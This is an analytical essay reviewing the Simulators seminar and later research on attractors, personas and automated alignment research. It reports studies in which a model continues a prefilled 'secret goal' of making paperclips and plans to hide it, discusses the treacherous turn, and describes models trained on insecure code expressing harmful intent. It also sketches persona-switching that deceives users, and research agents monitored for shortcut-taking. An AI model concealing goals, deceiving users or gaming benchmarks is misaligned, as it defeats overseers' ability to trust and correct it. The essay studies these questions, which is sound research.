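The post lists examples of attractors but measures none. Researchers have since measured them, mostly by feeding a model's whole output back to it. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had a range of open and commercial models paraphrase a varied collection of human-written texts 15 times each, always starting from the latest version. The paraphrases settled into short cycles in which the same few wordings kept coming back, even though there are countless ways to reword a paragraph.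 This happened across models, prompts and text lengths. Changing the sampling settings, or alternating between prompts or between models, disturbed the cycles only slightly.

This is good evidence for attractors in wording, since a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning fixed. The experiment also avoids the problem with growing sequences, because each round replaces the old text, so the state can recur.

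Conversations between models are a better test of whether meanings converge. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) converted every message of such dialogues into a vector with SBERT, a sentence encoder of the type the seminar had suggested, and followed each dialogue through the resulting space. The two speakers moved along similar paths. Dialogues by the same model ended in a common region even with different random seeds, and different models' regions overlapped only partly.

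The researchers were particularly interested in the "spiritual bliss attractor", a known tendency of some models to drift into spiritual language and then into strings of symbols when they talk to each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the dialogues into six phases, the last two of which count as the attractor. Four models reached these phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there: Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. In the seminar's terms, the pattern looks absorbing as well as attracting, at least for the length of these dialogues. But each model's dialogues also started in a common region, so their shared ending is weaker evidence of an attractor than if they had started far apart.

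*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports a smaller change in a comparison of the emotional tone of early and late messages for six models. The average admiration score rose from 0.059 to 0.213 for Gemini Flash Lite and from 0.026 to 0.136 for Qwen 3.5. It also rose for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, but fell slightly for Grok 4.1 and Nemotron. Anger scores stayed close to zero in the models with reported values. A rising average does not by itself establish an attractor, since conversations can all become more admiring without becoming more alike. The differences between models also suggest that any laws of this kind describe particular models and their training, including post-training, more than generated text in general.

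### Rules of conversation and drama

The seminar also proposed looser regularities drawn from the study of human language and storytelling. The philosopher Paul Grice described four maxims that people generally follow in conversation: give as much information as needed and no more, do not say what you believe to be false, be relevant, and be clear. If a prompt mentions two bottles of wine on a table, a model is unlikely to write later that there were three. The two statements are logically consistent, since a table with three bottles also has two on it, but a writer who meant three would normally have said so, and the model has learned from such writers.

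Chekhov's gun, the dramatic principle that a gun on stage in the first act should go off later, suggests that the bottles will matter to the plot. The Simulators seminar sequence proposes that people could use this to steer a model by including in the prompt an object that calls for the kind of event they want to study. Other conventions may work against them. A prompt about brilliant researchers who set out to solve AI alignment might produce a solution or a tragedy in which everyone overlooks a fatal flaw.

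Changing one detail can also have many side effects. The sequence relates this to what the psychologist Paul Meehl called the "crud factor", the fact that almost everything correlates with almost everything else. Wine bottles in a prompt make a dinner party more likely, but also a romantic date or a history of alcoholism. Somebody who adds them to test one idea changes all these probabilities at once.

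For these reasons the authors would not rely on such laws where safety is at stake. The laws are rules of thumb that context can override. For example, a con artist in a story has reason to be unclear, so a model that writes him well will break Grice's last maxim. The authors added that people may end up depending on rules like these anyway if they build transformative AI with deep learning.

A more basic weakness is that the post gives no rule for which convention applies. It can explain the researchers' success by the prompt's description of them and their failure by the conventions of tragedy. Chekhov's gun could be tested by counting how often an object from the prompt matters later, across many stories and genres. The post reports no such count, and it acknowledges that its theory could not yet answer in detail the three questions it began with.

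### Physics, or linguistics

Erik, who had found the errors in the propositions, also doubted the comparison with physics. Physicists often start from a simple rule and want to know how it produces complicated patterns. A language model's rule is already enormously complicated, and Erik suspected that the text it generates is not much more complicated. If so, it would make more sense to study the network than to treat it as a black box and watch its output. Erik thought that Lyapunov exponents could still become useful tools, but expected few deep insights into how AI systems think. The objection assumed that most of the computation happens inside the network between one token and the next, which Erik noted could change if AI systems relied more on written chains of reasoning or on interactions between many models. Both have since become common, which strengthens the case for studying trajectories.

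metasemi's note accepts the difference that Erik pointed out. In quantum mechanics a compact equation acts on a vast state, while in GPT a vast network acts on a small one, so metasemi did not expect a short formula for the laws of text. The comparison with physics was only an analogy. A model can write about Harry Potter casting a spell as readily as about an engineer building a bridge, and its "physics" has to cover both.

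Some readers thought that semiotic physics would merge with physics if a model became good enough to simulate, atom by atom, the people whose writing it imitates. metasemi answered with a thought experiment about a large collection of texts that came either from people or from such a simulator, with no way to tell which. Nobody would explain human writing with the Schrödinger equation, because explanations in terms of meaning are far more useful. The same explanations would work for the simulator's texts, so semiotic physics would converge with human semantics rather than with physics. This argument assumes that the model reproduces human thought in enough detail to contain human meanings, which metasemi offered as a hypothesis to test for actual models.

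If the subject is meaning in language, it is not clear why it needs a new name. The commenter ejb, a doctoral student in computational cognitive science, asked why the group did not call it computational linguistics. Linguists already study linguistic tokens, and some build mathematical models of how languages change over time. The seminar's posts do not use the distinctions semiotics is known for, such as that between symbols and icons. metasemi replied that "physics" was meant to suggest a lower level of analysis, closer to the firing of neurons than to linguistics. ejb was not convinced, because most work on language models ignores such details and describes patterns in what the models write. The seminar's own proposals support ejb's view. Grice's maxims are a standard topic in pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that deals with context, and the seminar recommended research in pragmatics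 as a guide to the laws it was looking for.

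## Whether simulators would help to solve alignment

The seminar's opening post presents the study of simulators as a way to help solve alignment. It starts with the deliberately crude idea of prompting a strong model with "the solution to the alignment problem is" and letting it finish the sentence. The group expected this to fail because models make things up, reason poorly and are hard to steer. A base model would also continue the sentence the way people usually do, and nobody has yet written a correct solution.

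The group planned to first develop a theory of simulators, supported by theorems and experiments. Researchers would then use the theory to design simulations that reliably produce useful alignment research. The group wanted these simulations to extend human thinking rather than replace it, and warned against aiming for output that only looks good. For example, a person could question a panel of simulated scientists, although the conventions of fiction might steer the panel towards a dramatic failure.

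The group acknowledged a worry that this task is "alignment-complete", meaning that building such a simulator is as hard as solving alignment. Anyone who relies on simulated research has to check it or have good reason to trust the process behind it, and the same is true of research by any other AI. The group answered that simulators are not agents and claimed that this gives them three advantages.

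### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the scores may rise without the pupils learning more. Similarly, an AI system that is rewarded when reviewers like its research may learn to impress reviewers. The seminar argued that simulators are less exposed to this problem because their training optimizes only for predicting the data.

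This is true of a base model's training, but its users want correct research, not typical text. Once they choose among prompts or samples by how good the results look, they are optimizing for a measure again. Suppose a reviewer's score for a draft is the sum of its quality and its persuasiveness, which vary independently along bell curves. If quality has a standard deviation of one point and persuasiveness has a standard deviation of three, the best-scoring of 100 drafts will be about 7.9 points above average, but only 0.8 of those points will come from quality. The selection favors persuasive drafts even though training didn't reward the simulator for persuading anyone.

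### Survival and the treacherous turn

A treacherous turn, Bostrom's term, occurs when an AI cooperates while weak and turns against its developers once they can no longer stop it. Such an AI needs a lasting goal and a reason to stay in operation until it can achieve that goal. The seminar argued that this danger is smaller with simulators because they, and in particular their simulacra, do not optimize for survival by default.

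Janus argues that prediction training gives the simulator no incentive to resist being switched off. This argument is much less convincing for simulacra, which can have goals that the simulator lacks. Most characters in human writing want to stay alive. Human writing also includes many stories about AIs that hide their intentions, and a good predictor of text should be able to continue those stories.

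*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants. They wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, a remark about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", planned how to hide this goal and then gave an ordinary answer. Paperclips are the standard example in stories about AI takeover, and the paper calls it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. The experiment suggests that a model can take both a goal and the habit of concealing it from its training text. It isn't evidence that the model has a secret goal outside the experiment, because the researchers supplied the premise that there was one.

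A simulated character's goal can have real effects if a program carries out what the character writes. A command to delete a file works the same way whether or not the network has goals of its own.

Even a character with good intentions may not be safe. Marks and colleagues consider a story like *Breaking Bad*, in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt. The character doesn't plan this, so someone who examined its intentions early in the story would find nothing wrong.

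### Many perspectives at once

A simulator can also run many simulacra together, such as a mathematician, a security engineer and a skeptic who discuss the same proposal. How much this helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. If nine reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

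Simulacra from one model share a network and its training data, so their errors will not be fully independent. A simulated skeptic may object to a simulated mathematician's proof, but neither can use a fact the network never learned. One commenter on the opening post wanted a way to tell whether the same simulacrum is acting through different texts. Without such a method, it is hard to know how many perspectives a simulation contains.

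The group hoped to support all three claims more rigorously later in the sequence, but the work on semiotic physics contains no theorem or experiment about any of them. The case for simulators therefore still depends on informal arguments about what prediction training rewards.

### Whether AI help matters for alignment research

One reader doubted that AI would do much for alignment research. They used ChatGPT for some writing, but only as they would use Google or a word processor, and called hopes for more than that wishful thinking. They quoted the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who thinks that people in the field too often leave the hard parts, such as understanding agency and what happens inside neural networks, to some future AI.

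janus replied that GPT-3 had been transformative. The ideas behind *Simulators* had taken shape over hundreds of hours of writing with it, after months of learning how to steer it, and janus did not expect others to benefit as much without better tools. janus also expected AI to become superhuman at many things quite soon. Another of janus's examples was GPT's work on the semiotic physics post, although the errors in that post's propositions support the skeptic.

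Kirchner has since helped to test the question directly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), he worked with Wen, Qiu and others to have AI agents study how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better than human researchers, reaching 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct labels. This cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

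In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes. For every benchmark, a separate evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

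(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53%, but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark.

For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. On seven problems, the team compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents did not seem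 to need human direction, since 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not.

These are strong results for AI-assisted alignment research, but they do not support the seminar's case for simulators. The agents had gone through post-training and were pursuing a score, so Goodhart's law fully applied to them. When they optimized for a single benchmark, the gains did not generalize. The researchers also had to hide test data, check for lost capabilities and use a monitor to look for shortcuts in the agents' code. Variety did not clearly help either, since scores kept rising as the range of ideas narrowed slightly. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

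AI does much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI-written safety proposals on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. It estimated that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all models were within two standard deviations of chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The tested models were not base models either.

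janus was right that AI would become useful for much more than writing, but the skeptic's objection still applies to the problems Wentworth called hard, for which nobody has a benchmark to settle whether an answer is right. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests connecting the two kinds of work by having automated researchers improve the methods for evaluating AI output and detecting AI systems that secretly work against their overseers.

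### What further training does to a simulator

The sequence noted that post-training can weaken or remove a model's simulator property, and ranked understanding this effect "very high" among its priorities. The effect matters because janus denied that a simulator is an agent mainly on the grounds that its training never scores the consequences of its own text. Reinforcement learning, however, has the model write its own text and rewards it according to the result.

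How much of the simulator remains depends partly on how hard training pushes. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of this penalty, the ideal result of training gives a text *x* a probability proportional to

*p*(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β),

where *p* is the base model's probability and *r* is the reward. Suppose the base model gives a correct answer a probability of 1%, and only correct answers earn a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the probability of a correct answer rises to 7%, and with β = 0.1 it rises to 99.6%. In both cases, the trained model is a reweighted version of the base model. But when the penalty is weak, the base model's original probabilities no longer say much about what the trained model will do. The formula also leaves open whether the network achieves this with its old mechanisms or with new ones.

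In the essay *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) applied the simulator framing to chat assistants. When developers first asked models to play a helpful AI assistant, the training data contained no such character. Instructions and post-training defined the character only partly, and later models learned more about it from what people had written about earlier assistants. nostalgebraist therefore worried that safety researchers who publish predictions of treacherous AI may help make those predictions come true.

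The commenter evhub replied that such writing might change the odds between a good and a bad persona by "a couple bits" (a factor of about four), whereas post-training changes them by many orders of magnitude. janus was less confident that post-training removes what a model has learned. If models started to imitate Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and developers penalized any mention of it, the models might learn to conceal what they know about Sydney, and this habit of deception could spread to other subjects. janus would rather train them to acknowledge Sydney's influence and behave differently.

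Kirchner also responded to the essay later in 2025, in *Jan's Shortform*, calling the simulator framing "very productive" for base models but saying that it "really struggles" to describe post-training. Simulator theory would still apply if post-training only strengthened some of the base model's circuits and weakened others, but Kirchner now believed that enough reinforcement learning creates new circuits. Kirchner wrote that when researchers look inside an assistant recommending a restaurant, they find a circuit about restaurants and no sign of a network predicting what a helpful AI would answer.

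Garrett Baker, another commenter, asked for evidence and doubted that current methods could tell these possibilities apart. New circuits might also be built largely out of old ones. nostalgebraist pointed to research in which models represent the assistant's character and these representations affect what they write. nostalgebraist conceded that there was no similar evidence of models representing the predictor behind the character, but saw no reason to expect any. Knowing that there is a predictor would not help to predict what the assistant does. Kirchner's restaurant example is therefore weak evidence against the framing, although the argument about large amounts of reinforcement learning does not depend on the example.

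### The persona selection model

The persona selection model follows the direction that Bereska and Gavves recommended and applies the simulator framing to chat assistants. Marks and colleagues, who name janus among their predecessors, propose that a model learns to simulate many personas in pre-training and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would give the answer it contains.

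Their main evidence concerns how models generalize. A model trained to write insecure code for users who did not ask for it may also start to express a desire to harm people. Training on the same code does not have this effect if the prompts ask for insecure code. This makes sense if training changes the character, because someone who adds security holes unasked may be malicious, while someone who adds them on request is only following instructions. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds claimed that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century.

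A critic on LessWrong objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed harmless would also have fitted the theory. The critic wanted predictions made in advance. One of the authors replied that the training examples did not look like ordinary carelessness, because the model inserted flaws for no apparent reason. The critic was not persuaded about the code but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

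*Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*, an essay on ways of thinking about simulators, warns that people can stretch a theory to fit data that it did not predict. Marks and colleagues may do this when they suggest that a model makes mistakes few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, because it cannot play the Assistant well. This explanation may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

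They also report a result that counts against treating assistants as pure predictors. They wrote a user's message announcing a coin flip, in which heads would lead to a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and tails to one that it dislikes. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it. In one example, heads meant a probability problem and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water supply. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over 50 variants, it consistently favored the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually stayed near 50%. The model was continuing the user's message, so post-training had changed more than how it writes the Assistant's lines.

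The paper leaves open how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that only plays the role. In an intermediate case, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob when asked about them. The system would then deceive its users without any character telling a lie, and a check of the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

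More reinforcement learning could make such mechanisms more common. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more chance to develop goals outside any persona, though they did not find their theory less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. nostalgebraist has the impression that assistants' personas are becoming less coherent even as the models become more capable (*llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*). Another commenter on the persona selection model expected reinforcement learning to keep reshaping the Assistant until the character can no longer be distinguished from the network. If that happens, the simulacrum's goals will also be the system's goals, and the seminar's argument from non-agency will no longer apply.
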